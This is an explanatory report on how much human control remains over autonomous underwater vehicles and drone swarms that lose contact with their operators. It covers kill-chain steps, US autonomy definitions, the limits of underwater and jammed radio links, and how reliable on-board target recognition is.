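# Human Control of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles and Drone Swarms That Operate out of Contact

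## What are these weapons, and what does it mean for a human to control them?

Armed drones and underwater vehicles increasingly carry their own AI models so they can keep working when their operators cannot reach them. An ordinary drone depends on its link, meaning any communication channel between a vehicle and its operators, to send back pictures and receive commands. Seawater blocks most radio signals, long distances weaken them, and an opponent can jam them. Militaries have therefore moved parts of an attack, such as recognising a vehicle or steering into it, from the operator to an onboard computer. People can still direct and restrain such a weapon, but they have to do much of this before launch, and states disagree about whether that is enough control.

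On 13 September 2026 the Royal Navy launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo from XV Excalibur, a crewless British submersible nearly 40 feet long, at a test range in Scotland, according to Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026). Excalibur is an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), an uncrewed submersible that steers itself; navies often write UUV, for uncrewed underwater vehicle. The launch was a proof of concept for fitting one ally's weapon to another's vessel, and it did not settle who would decide to fire in a war. Engineers designed Excalibur to run autonomously or under remote control, and in 2025 operators in Australia steered it through British waters, according to TechRadar's *US Navy puts its Mk 48 torpedo on British robotic submarine*. If a similar vehicle on a wartime patrol detected a submarine several days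 after its last contact with shore, no person would know. Whether it fired a torpedo would depend on the software and instructions that people loaded before it sailed.

Something close to this already happens often in the air. For example, jamming might cut the video and command channels of six Ukrainian attack drones on their way to a Russian column. Many Ukrainian drones now have a function that their crews call target lock, which UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes, drawing on Business Insider's reporting. A person finds and chooses a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software, and the drone can then continue to that target if the link fails. If four of the six operators had marked a target before the jamming began, people chose the targets for those four drones. The other two have no target and may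 turn back, come down or start searching for one themselves, depending on their lost-link behaviour, which is what someone programmed them to do when the link fails. The six drones are a swarm if they also coordinate with one another and take commands as a group.

The AUV and the drones are both edge systems, which run their AI models on their own computers instead of on a distant server. A model here is a program that engineers train on examples, such as thousands of pictures of tanks, instead of writing out rules for what a tank looks like. The model has to be on board because the link to the machine can fail. If a drone had to send its pictures to a server for analysis, a jammer that cut it off from its operator would also stop it from recognising targets. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that Russia and Ukraine have both worked since at least mid-2023 on drones that store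 an image of a target and stay locked on as it moves, and that Ukraine did so because its drones kept losing their signal before they arrived.

In October 2026, Starshield, a satellite internet service that the Pentagon funds, faltered while Ukrainian units were flying drones that depended on it. NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* relays a commander's account that the video feeds stopped, many of the drones fell from the sky, and the losses came to more than $1 million. The service had failed without any jamming, but the result is much the same for a drone that can't continue on its own.

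### The steps of an attack

An attack has roughly six steps, which soldiers often call the kill chain. A person or machine has to find an object, identify what it is and whose it is, track it, decide whether to attack it, strike it, and assess what the strike did. People can do some of these steps themselves and leave others to machines.

*Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes one attack. A reconnaissance drone detected movement at a tree line and zoomed in, showing an enemy vehicle on the operator's screen. The unit's commander, Heorhii Volkov, ordered a strike. A second drone took off about 20 km from the target and stayed locked on the vehicle despite a poor link until the drone dived. Other drones confirmed the hit. The second drone handled the tracking and final steering after people had looked at the vehicle and a person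 had decided to strike it.

Operators and drones can also divide the work in other ways. In an interview for *Without GPS and constant communication*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert described an operator who guides a drone to the area where a target should be. The drone then searches for the target and identifies it alone. The table compares that arrangement with the target-lock attack and the imagined AUV patrol. The AUV entry applies only if commanders have allowed the vehicle to fire without asking permission, which they need not do.

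| Step | Drone with target lock, jammed after marking | Drone that searches an area alone | AUV on patrol with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | People, using a reconnaissance drone | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | People | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Decide | A person, before the link fails | People choose the area and the kind of target; the machine picks the object | People choose the area and the kind of target before sailing; the machine picks the vessel |
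| Strike | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | People, if another drone is watching | People, if another drone is watching | Perhaps nobody until the vehicle reports |

In the second and third arrangements, people still set a target profile, which describes the signals or features that the weapon treats as a target. They also set mission limits, which restrict the area, the time, the type of target and the number of attacks. But they no longer look at the particular object before the weapon hits it.

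*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that AI in the Ukrainian war had taken over single functions, such as tracking or the last stretch of navigation, and that such systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. These steps depend on each other, though. An operator who approves whatever the software has outlined in red formally makes the decision to engage, but that decision is only as good as the software's identification of the target.

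### Three categories and three loops

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, but the 2023 text still appears to be current. The directive classifies weapons by whether a human or the machine selects the target, with little weight given to how sophisticated the machine is.

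An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that needs no permission to attack but is designed to let operators watch it and "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It may still act alone to find and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, provided that the operator chooses what to engage.

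A particular flotilla of enemy ships counts as a selected group, but a general class of target, or a specific type such as one model of tank, does not. So the drone that flies on to a marked truck is semi-autonomous, while an AUV ordered to sink any submarine of a certain class inside a patrol box is autonomous, even if its commander set the limits of the box carefully.

Some cases are borderline. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a hypothetical example in which a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that its reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it does, the software has to judge which tanks were part of the group the commander selected.

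Journalists and academics more often speak of a "loop" of decision-making, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the two vocabularies:

| US category | Loop term | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Selects the target or the specific group |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop an engagement |
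| Autonomous, without supervision | Human out of the loop | Sets the terms before activation |

The match is rough because "in the loop" suggests someone at the controls, yet the category includes fire-and-forget missiles, which operators may be unable to call back. It also includes munitions that lock on to a target only after launch, if the crew uses tactics that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will have only their selected targets in view. The loop terms are still in use, including in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a 2026 revision of that doctrine describes a future shift from humans in the loop to AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring".

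A weapon may also be capable of more than its users allow. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends as much on the choice to let it act alone as on its capacity to do so. That seems right as a description of practice, but the US definition depends on what a weapon "can" do, and the Department of Defense treats a weapon that can attack either with or without an operator's decision as autonomous when deciding whether it needs senior approval. A restriction imposed by a setting or an order is easier to lift than one built into the hardware.

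Swarms are also hard to fit into these categories, because the drone that finds a target need not be the one that strikes it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines the sensor feeds, selects the targets and chooses when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, asking whether any single drone is autonomous overlooks the software that selects the targets.

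### What goes when the link goes

An operator can supervise a weapon only while a communications link connects them. Consider a swarm that may select and attack vehicles in a given area while an operator watches the video and can order it to stop. If jamming cuts the link, the swarm still has permission to select and attack, but the operator can no longer stop it. The operator has gone from being on the loop to being out of the loop, unless the swarm is programmed to break off when it loses the link.

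A semi-autonomous weapon loses less human control when it loses contact, because a person has already chosen its target, but the operator can no longer call off the attack. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, described a test near Kyiv in which a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law locked on to an old Lada and dived at it under its own guidance. Just before impact, the operator took over and called off the attack to save the car for the next run. In combat, an operator could do the same if a bus pulled in front of the target or a soldier turned out to be friendly, but not if the drone was jammed.

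The Department of Defense lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of weapon failure. It also requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to either end the engagement or get more input from its operator. A weapon that is out of contact can only end the engagement. The AUV on its patrol is out of contact from the start, so on-board limits have to replace the operator's stop command.

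### Two standards of control

"Meaningful human control" is one of two competing phrases for the role people should have in using such a weapon. The British organisation Article 36 brought it into the debate in 2013, and many states and campaigners have since adopted it. It requires people to keep real influence over, and responsibility for, each use of force. The Turkish outlet Anews reported in November 2026 that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target people.

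The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. US officials have said that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no single level of judgment fits every weapon and setting.

Neither phrase has an agreed test. They differ most clearly for the AUV. A commander who studied the patrol area, approved the target profile and set an end date has exercised judgment over the use of force, and under the American standard that may be enough. Someone who asks for control over each use of force will want to know what influence the commander still had when the torpedo was launched. This dispute involves moral arguments as well as the wording.

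### Older weapons that nobody could call back

Weapons have been able to finish an attack on their own since at least 1943, when Germany and the United States both introduced torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. German submarine crews had orders to dive and go quiet after firing so that their own torpedo would not home in on them. But crews had usually detected a ship and fired in its direction, so these torpedoes would count as semi-autonomous in today's American terms.

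Naval mines give people less control over the target than torpedoes do. People choose where to lay a mine and what triggers it, which may be contact, a magnetic field, sound or a change in water pressure, but the victim is whichever ship comes along. States tried to restrain this by treaty in 1907. The US Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service in the late 1970s, combined a mine with a torpedo. It was a capsule moored in deep water that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected one. CAPTOR is the closest predecessor of the torpedo-armed AUV, but the comparison fits awkwardly with the American definitions because the Department of Defense's directive excludes mines.

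The Israeli Harpy did something similar in the air from the early 1990s. It flew over an area, searched for enemy radar emissions and dived on a radar when it found one. Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Harpy and the mines show that such a weapon does not need AI.

On-board AI widens the range of targets. The older weapons responded to a signal the target gave off, so they worked only against things with a distinctive noise, magnetic field or radar beam. A model that uses camera images can in principle look for anything its makers have enough pictures of, including trucks and people, but many military trucks and combatants look like civilian ones. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares what the camera sees with stored examples and steers accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

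It also stretches the time and distance over which a weapon can act alone. A homing torpedo runs for minutes. A mine may wait for months, but it stays where people put it and they can mark it on a chart. An AUV could wait as long as a mine and also move, and the longer it is away, the less its commander can rely on what they knew about the area at launch. The expert who described the searching drone to UNN similarly worried that during flights of 200 km without an operator, an error could turn the weapon on friendly forces or civilians.

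These weapons are also unpredictable in two ways. First, as Anews notes, the user of any autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, which was already true of mines. Second, engineers could write down what would set off a mine, but they cannot write down what a trained model will classify as a target, because that depends on millions of learned numbers that no one can read as a rule. They have to find out by testing the model in whatever conditions they think to try.

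## Why can operators not stay in contact?

Operators could catch many of a model's mistakes if they saw what it had found before it attacked. This requires a link that can send them an image and carry their answer back in time. An order to stop might take only a hundred bits, while a modest sonar image of 100 kilobytes takes 800,000. Several of the links described below can carry the order but can't deliver the image before the target has moved on.

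### Radio in seawater

Salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives small currents in the water, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. Physicists measure the loss by the skin depth, which is the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value. For a good conductor such as seawater the formula is

δ = √(2 / (μσω))

where μ is the magnetic permeability of the water (practically that of empty space), σ is its conductivity, and ω is 2π times the frequency f. With the constants filled in, this becomes the shortcut that Space Academy, an Australian website, gives: δ ≈ 500/√(σf) metres. Seawater has a conductivity of about 4 siemens per metre, so at 10 kHz the skin depth is 500/√(4 × 10,000) = 500/200 = 2.5 m.

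Every 2.5 m of depth removes 63% of the wave's remaining amplitude, so at 20 m the wave has about 1/3,000 of the amplitude it had just below the surface. Space Academy says the greatest depth for reception in normal seawater is probably 20 m, though some estimates are twice that.

Higher radio frequencies carry more data but fade over a much shorter distance in seawater. In Durham University's *Answer to Electromagnetism Example Question 11* (2021), a 3 MHz wave has a skin depth of 13 cm, and 2 m of seawater weakens it almost five million times. At 1 GHz, close to mobile phone frequencies, the skin depth is about 1 cm, according to *Cellular Communications in Ocean Waves for Maritime Internet of Things* (2020). The live video links that aerial drones use therefore cannot reach a vehicle underwater.

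Navies use very low radio frequencies to reach submarines. Haigh, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* that the transmitters need enormous antennas on land and that the signals carry at most tens of bits per second, almost always in one direction. From 1989 to 2004 the US Navy ran two transmitters, in Wisconsin and Michigan, at 76 Hz, where the formula gives a skin depth of about 29 m. They could send only short coded messages. According to Space Academy, these were mostly instructions for a submarine to come up to where it could receive a longer message.

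An AUV near the surface could receive a recall order this way but could not acknowledge it, so its commander would not know whether the order had arrived. Simulations in *Surface electromagnetic waves at gradual interfaces between lossy media* (2021) suggest that a 10 kHz signal could travel about 500 m along a sandy seabed. That range might help a vehicle near a fixed station, but not one on a distant patrol.

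### Sound and light under water

Sound travels much further than radio in water, so most underwater vehicles communicate through acoustic modems, which turn data into sound. The sound travels at about 1,500 m per second, so if the nearest receiver is 15 km away, a message takes 10 seconds to arrive and the answer takes another 10. An operator could often tolerate this delay, since a ship travelling at 15 knots moves about 150 m in those 20 seconds.

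The low data rate is a bigger problem. At 1 kbit/s, sending the 100-kilobyte sonar image takes more than 13 minutes, and in that time the same ship travels over 6 km.

Modems are slower over longer distances, and published figures for their speed differ. The survey *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) lists up to 100 kbit/s within 1 km, about 20 kbit/s from 1 to 5 km, about 10 kbit/s from 5 to 100 km, and at most 1 kbit/s beyond that. The long-range figures look optimistic, since the same survey reports that the low frequencies suited to long distances support only tens to hundreds of bits per second, and Haigh and colleagues give a few kbit/s. *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) reports field experiments with modems that sent 100 bit/s and needed about 5 seconds between transmissions.

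Militaries also want modems from different makers to communicate with one another. In March 2017, NATO adopted a common acoustic standard, JANUS, so that submarines, robots and divers can announce themselves and exchange short messages. Its signal hops between 13 frequencies, which keeps echoes off the seabed and surface from blurring one symbol into the next but slows transmission to at most 125 bit/s.

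*Comparative Analysis of Throughput Maximization Strategies in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (Cosimo, Montanari and colleagues, 2024) compares JANUS with a faster method in two shallow Italian harbours. The team placed one low-cost modem at a dockside and another on a boat, and sent at least 50 packets of data in each test. JANUS delivered more packets than the faster method, including all of them in most of the tests at La Spezia. The faster method usually moved more data in total, but at its widest setting no packets arrived, which the team thought was probably due to interference from a nearby yacht's echo sounder. JANUS seems the better choice for a stop order, since losing the order is worse than receiving it a few seconds later. However, it drains the battery faster, using 3 to 30 times as much energy for each bit sent.

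Light can carry far more data than sound, but only over very short distances. Haigh and colleagues cite experiments in which lasers sent 10 Gbit/s through 28 to 38 m of coastal water. In simulations, fast links reach more than 1,000 m in clear ocean, but murky or moving water degrades them. Their practical use today is to connect vehicles that are close together. An operator benefits only if one of those vehicles, or a station on the seabed, has its own connection to shore.

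| Underwater link | Data rate | Time to send a 100-kilobyte image |
|---|---|---|
| Research modem in field experiments | 100 bit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| JANUS at its top rate | 125 bit/s | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Acoustic link at 1 kbit/s | 1 kbit/s | 13 minutes |
| Fast commercial acoustic modem | 62.5 kbit/s | 13 seconds |
| Experimental laser, up to 38 m | 10 Gbit/s | Less than a thousandth of a second |

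Engineers can reduce the amount of image data a vehicle has to send. *Above and Below* (2026), a paper on robots that build a shared map from sonar and other sensors, gives the 62.5 kbit/s figure for commercial modems and finds that raw sonar images still take up a lot of bandwidth. Its robots instead selected the sonar returns that stood out from the background and packed them into rectangles. Their messages then averaged between about 1 and 3.4 kbit/s across three test sites, which an acoustic link can carry. This works for mapping a harbour wall, but an operator deciding whether a contact was a warship would see only what the software had kept, and a mistake in that selection might not be visible in the data that arrived.

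### Why a vehicle may stay silent

Even a working link can be dangerous to use. Sound from a modem spreads through the water, and an opponent with underwater microphones may detect it and work out the direction it came from. A commander may therefore order an AUV to send nothing and only receive messages, which does not give it away, but then nobody on shore learns what it has found.

*Hydrodynamic Whispering* (2026) proposes a quieter method, in which one vehicle makes small movements in the water and a neighbour senses them, much as a fish does. In its simulations, the link worked at 20 bit/s but failed at 100 bit/s. The method would connect vehicles travelling side by side but would not reach an operator ashore.

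To use ordinary radio or a satellite, an AUV has to come up and raise an antenna, or float one on a buoy. Radar or a camera can then spot the antenna, and a receiver can locate its transmissions. NATO's research centre instead links underwater robots to shore through gateway buoys, which pick up sound from below and pass messages on by radio or satellite. Someone has to put the buoys in place, and the vehicle has to stay within acoustic range of one, which is easier in a home harbour than off an enemy coast.

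Scheduled surfacing is a compromise between control and concealment. An AUV that surfaced every 12 hours could send its images by satellite within seconds and receive new instructions. Its operators could shorten the mission, move the patrol area or call the vehicle home. They could rarely decide what to do about a particular moving ship, because a ship travelling at 15 knots that the AUV found just after diving could be 180 nautical miles away by the next contact. Surfacing more often would give operators more control, but it would also give an opponent more chances to find the vehicle.

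### Jamming and the horizon

Radio works well in air, so an opponent who wants to cut a drone's contact with its operator has to interfere with the signal. A jammer transmits on the frequencies the drone's receiver uses, and whether it succeeds depends on the ratio of jamming power to signal power at that receiver. Distance matters as much as transmitter power, because in open air received power falls with the square of the distance. If an operator and a jammer transmit with equal power and similar antennas, and the drone is 10 km from the operator and 1 km from the jammer, the jamming arrives 100 times stronger than the command.

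Defenders tend to put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so jamming usually gets stronger relative to the operator's signal as a drone approaches its target. The operator is therefore most likely to lose control in the last part of the flight, when they would have the best view of the target and the most reason to change their mind. Commands and video can also fail separately, because the drone receives the commands and the operator's station receives the video. An operator may still be watching the target after losing the ability to turn the drone away.

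Drones can also lose contact without being jammed. The radio signals that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block them. Over flat ground, the horizon is about 36 km away from a height of 100 m, but only 11 km from 10 m. A drone that flies low to avoid radar, or dives at a vehicle, can lose its line of sight to the operator. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) gives the radio range of Ukraine's short-range attack drones as roughly 15 km.

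### What it costs to keep the link

Fibre-optic cable is the most effective way to keep a person in control of an aerial drone. The drone unrolls a thin glass fibre that carries video and commands as light. Radio jamming does not affect this link, but the spool limits the drone's range and payload, as Dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) explains. The drone also emits no radio signal that a defender could detect. UA.News' *Russia has begun using "Molniya" drones equipped with fiber-optic cables* reports a Ukrainian presidential adviser's warning about Russian fibre drones that reach up to 30 km into Ukrainian territory while sending back high-quality pictures.

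Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026) that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. This weakens the argument that jamming forces attack drones to choose targets on their own. At short range, an army that can afford the cable can keep an operator watching until impact.

Price and distance limit the use of fibre-optic cable. UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber-optic cable amid a shortage of material* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the price of good fibre rose from about $4 per kilometre in the spring to nearly $30, so the cable for one 30 km drone can cost almost $1,000. Some makers are turning to satellite terminals at about $300 each, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026). Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber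 for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reports that a Chinese company sells reels of up to 100 km in Russia, but this does not show that drones routinely fly that far on cable.

Cables have also long been used under water, where submarine crews can steer heavyweight torpedoes such as the Mk 48 through a wire. If an uncrewed vessel launches the torpedo, however, the wire connects it to another computer, and a person can steer it through the wire only if the vessel itself is in contact.

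Relay drones extend a radio link over hills and beyond the horizon by passing the signal from one aircraft to the next. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that such networks need expensive equipment and that their video often lags well behind events. A delay of a few seconds may not matter when an operator is approving a strike on a parked truck, but it matters if the operator is watching for people walking up to it. The unit also has to buy, fly and protect each relay drone. Operators can use mobile phone networks instead, but these cover only some areas and are easier to jam.

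To reduce the effect of jamming, radios can change frequency many times a second in a pattern shared by the transmitter and receiver. A jammer then has to spread its power over a wider band, which lowers the ratio of jamming to signal on each channel. This helps against a weak or distant jammer, but a strong one close to its target may still block the link. All the drones in an area have to share the available band, so the method gets harder to use as their number grows.

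Satellites can keep operators in contact with drones beyond the horizon. Haigh and colleagues report delays of 25 to 70 milliseconds and speeds of up to 350 Mbit/s for commercial services in low orbit, which is enough for live video. Ukraine found a political weakness in late 2026. From the night of 13–14 October, its Starshield links began to cut out when a drone flew faster than about 100 mph (160 km/h). Full service returned on 24 October, but the speed limit came back in November and by the end of that month reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to TechRadar. One Ukrainian corps described dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h, during which a drone travels about 300 to 670 m with nobody in control.

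The speed cap affected longer-range strike drones and the interceptors that chase Russian drones. The Associated Press's *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine’s Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026) reports that President Zelenskyy complained that interceptors lost contact with their operators above the cap. In the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, military sources say that drone losses were extremely high on some missions and that other missions were cancelled.

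Nobody has accepted responsibility. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the service, has said that the US government sets the limits. The US secretary of state has said that such decisions are up to Musk, and SpaceX has denied that anything changed. So an operator who relies on a satellite link depends on people outside their chain of command. Alternatives exist, but Mint reports that the Israeli service HiSKY needs specialists present during missions and that European networks are smaller and have more expensive terminals.

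### What an operator can do over each link

To approve a strike, an operator needs evidence about the target and time to examine it. A veto requires less, but the operator must learn that an attack is coming, and the vehicle must wait long enough for a stop order to arrive. An operator can send a recall over a one-way link without knowing what the vehicle has found. The table assumes that the vehicle is programmed to request approval, wait for orders and follow them. If the link fails completely, the vehicle can only follow its lost-link programming.

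| Link | Approve a strike? | Veto a strike? | Recall the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable to a drone | Yes, on live video | Yes, until impact unless the cable breaks | Yes |
| Direct radio, clear of jamming and obstacles | Yes, on live video | Yes, though contact may fail in the final dive | Yes |
| Direct radio under effective jamming | No | No | No |
| Relay drones | Yes, on delayed video | Yes, but perhaps too late for a sudden change | Yes |
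| Satellite link to a drone | Yes, while the provider allows it | Yes, while the provider allows it | Yes, while the provider allows it |
| Satellite link to an AUV that surfaces on schedule | Yes, for fixed targets and seldom for moving ones | Only if the AUV holds its attack until it has surfaced | Yes, at the next surfacing |
| Underwater laser | Yes, within tens of metres of a connected vessel or station | Yes, within the same distance | Yes, within the same distance |
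| Fast acoustic link, up to about 1 km | Yes, on a sonar image | Yes | Yes |
| Slow acoustic link, many kilometres | Only on the software's short summary | Yes, if the AUV announces the attack and waits | Yes |
| Very-low-frequency radio | No | No, because the AUV cannot report a planned attack | Yes, without acknowledgement |

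## How well can an on-board model recognise a target?

A model can name a vehicle or ship correctly more than 95% of the time in conditions like those it was trained for. In new surroundings its accuracy can fall below 25%, and its confidence scores often do not reflect the drop, which matters most for a weapon that is out of contact.

### From sensor to decision

The software first runs a fast detection program that scans an image or recording for anything that stands out. A classifier then gives each find a label, such as "truck" or "tanker", and a score between 0 and 1. Tracking links the finds from one moment to the next, so that a moving truck is counted only once. The software then compares the object with the target profile, which may specify a speed or position as well as a label. If the object fits and its score is above a threshold that people have set, the software reports a target,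 or attacks it if people have allowed that.

An error early in this chain carries through to the end. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) uses a simple detector to pick out patches of seabed that reflect sound strongly, then a neural network to sort them into targets and non-targets. If the detector misses an object, the network never receives it.

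The score may not be a probability, even though it looks like one. Objects that score 0.9 are targets nine times out of ten only if engineers have checked the scores against real results and corrected them. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) points out that sonar classifiers don't show which sounds support a label or how the surroundings altered those sounds. An operator who receives "warship, 0.9" over a slow acoustic link therefore has little to check it against.

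### Cameras in the air and sonar under water

Engineers need relatively few military pictures to train a camera model if they start from one that has already learned edges, textures and shapes from ordinary photographs. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector at the Dutch defence laboratory TNO on 24 photographs of each of 15 military vehicles. On new photographs of seven of these vehicles, it scored 86.6 out of 100 for mean average precision, which measures how accurately a detector names and locates objects.

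Sonar images are much harder to collect. Synthetic aperture sonar combines many pings into one detailed picture, which requires a slow and very steady track. Zhang (2026) reports in *SCTD 3.0* that this often yields only a few dozen usable images a day. The same object can look different at another sonar frequency or when sediment partly covers it, and different objects can produce very similar echoes. Moore and colleagues found that training a network first on ordinary photographs improved its results on sonar, and did so more than training it first on radar or ultrasound images.

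To recognise a distant ship, an AUV can listen for its engines and propellers. The speed of sound changes with temperature, salinity and depth, so sound bends as it passes through layers of water. Echoes from the surface and seabed also arrive at slightly different times. *A Multi-task Learning Balanced Attention Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2025) describes how these effects and background noise distort the signal a model has to recognise. The same ship can therefore sound different in another season or at another depth.

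Many published accuracy figures for recognising ships by sound are too high. Researchers often cut recordings into short clips and split them at random between training and testing. Clips of one ship then end up in both sets, and a model can score well by memorising individual ships. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) kept all recordings of a ship in the same set, and accuracy on two older collections fell by 10 to 48 percentage points. On their own collection of 3,175 vessels, the best model was right 66.5% of the time when distinguishing between four kinds of civilian ship and background noise.

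More recordings would improve accuracy, but slowly. Doubling the number of ships added about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of audio added about one. If that trend continued, reaching 90% accuracy would take recordings of more than a million ships, far more than there are in the world's merchant fleet. Navies have unpublished recordings, so their models may do better, but navies will also encounter ships they have never recorded.

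### What fits on board

An on-board computer drains the vehicle's battery and must shed its own heat. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that a model for detecting small objects in drone images processed 24 images a second on a small Nvidia computer with 8 GB of memory, drawing 11.4 watts. A larger computer with 32 GB processed 65 images a second. An AUV that drew 11.4 watts continuously for ten days would use about 2.7 kWh, which it could otherwise use for propulsion. It could save energy by running a simple detector all the time and the full model only when the simple one detects something.

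A computer's memory limits how many parameters, or learned numbers, a model can have. At two bytes each, 5.5 million parameters take up 11 MB, while 10 billion take up 20 GB, which is too much for the smaller computer.

Evidence is mixed on whether a small model is good enough. Moore and colleagues tested sonar networks on regions of seabed they had left out of training. They measured average precision, which is the share of alarms that are right, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. A network with under a million parameters scored 55, and the best one, with 58 million, scored 90. But a network with 303 million scored only 67, so design mattered as well as size. For ship sounds, *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (Soti, Sone and colleagues, 2026) found that a network with 157,000 parameters did slightly better than one 71 times larger.

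Engineers can also compress a large model by removing parts of it or storing its numbers less precisely. The method in *A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8* (2025) raised an aerial detector's speed from 26 to 68 images a second, while its average precision fell from 28.3 to 26.7. Precision fell about twice as much for small objects, which matters for a drone because distant targets look small.

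Compression can also break a model completely. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a farm system that measures cucumbers. Its engineers stored all of the detector's numbers in 8 bits, which allows only 256 different values. The output put positions between 0 and 640 on the same scale as confidence scores between 0 and 1. Each step on that scale was 7.71, so a confidence of 0.85 rounded to zero, and the detector found nothing, although it was the fastest version. Leaving the last part of the network uncompressed fixed the fault. A weapon with this fault would only fail to attack, but engineers still have to test the compressed model as well as the original.

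### Why most alarms can be wrong

A model with a low error rate can still be wrong in most of its alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose an AUV or drone encounters 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets, and its model detects 95% of targets and gives a false alarm for 2% of everything else. On average, it will flag 9.5 targets and 19.8 other objects, so only about 32% of its alarms will be right. If the weapon attacked at every alarm, about two in three attacks would be on something that is not a lawful target.

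In general, if a share p of the objects are targets, the detection rate is D and the false alarm rate is F, then

share of alarms that are right = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

People can raise this share by setting a stricter threshold, but the weapon will then miss more targets. The rates below are invented to show the pattern. Engineers would have to measure the real rates for each model and place.

| Threshold | Targets detected | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
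|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 10% | 9.9 | 99 | 9% |
| As in the example | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Strict | 80% | 0.2% | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Very strict | 50% | 0.02% | 5 | 0.2 | 96% |

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. A loose threshold makes sense for a minehunting AUV that sends its finds to a person, since a false alarm wastes only a few minutes and a missed mine could sink a ship. A weapon that attacks without human approval needs a much stricter one.

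The same model also does worse where targets are rarer. Moore and colleagues used one set of sonar images with 159 non-targets for every target. At that ratio, only 23% of the example model's alarms would be correct. Moore and colleagues' average precision scores appear to come from sets with only about four non-targets per target, so the scores would probably be lower on a real survey.

A second look helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. If the weapon attacked only after two alarms about an object, and each look had the rates in the example, about 96% of its attacks would be right. But a rock that looks like a mine in one image will probably look like one in the next, so a view from another side or from a different kind of sensor should help more than another frame from the same camera.

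### Unfamiliar surroundings and look-alikes

All these calculations assume that the error rates stay the same in the field. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) shows why they may not. Shaya blanked out the middle of radar images to remove the vehicle, then trained and tested a network on the ground that remained. On a standard set of ten military vehicles, the network still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Much of a high score on this test can therefore come from the background.

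Shaya then trained a network on 40 kinds of civilian vehicle in two simple landscapes and tested it in a factory area, a city and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Showing the network only the vehicles, in both training and testing, raised accuracy to 30.8%, so the background explains only part of the drop.

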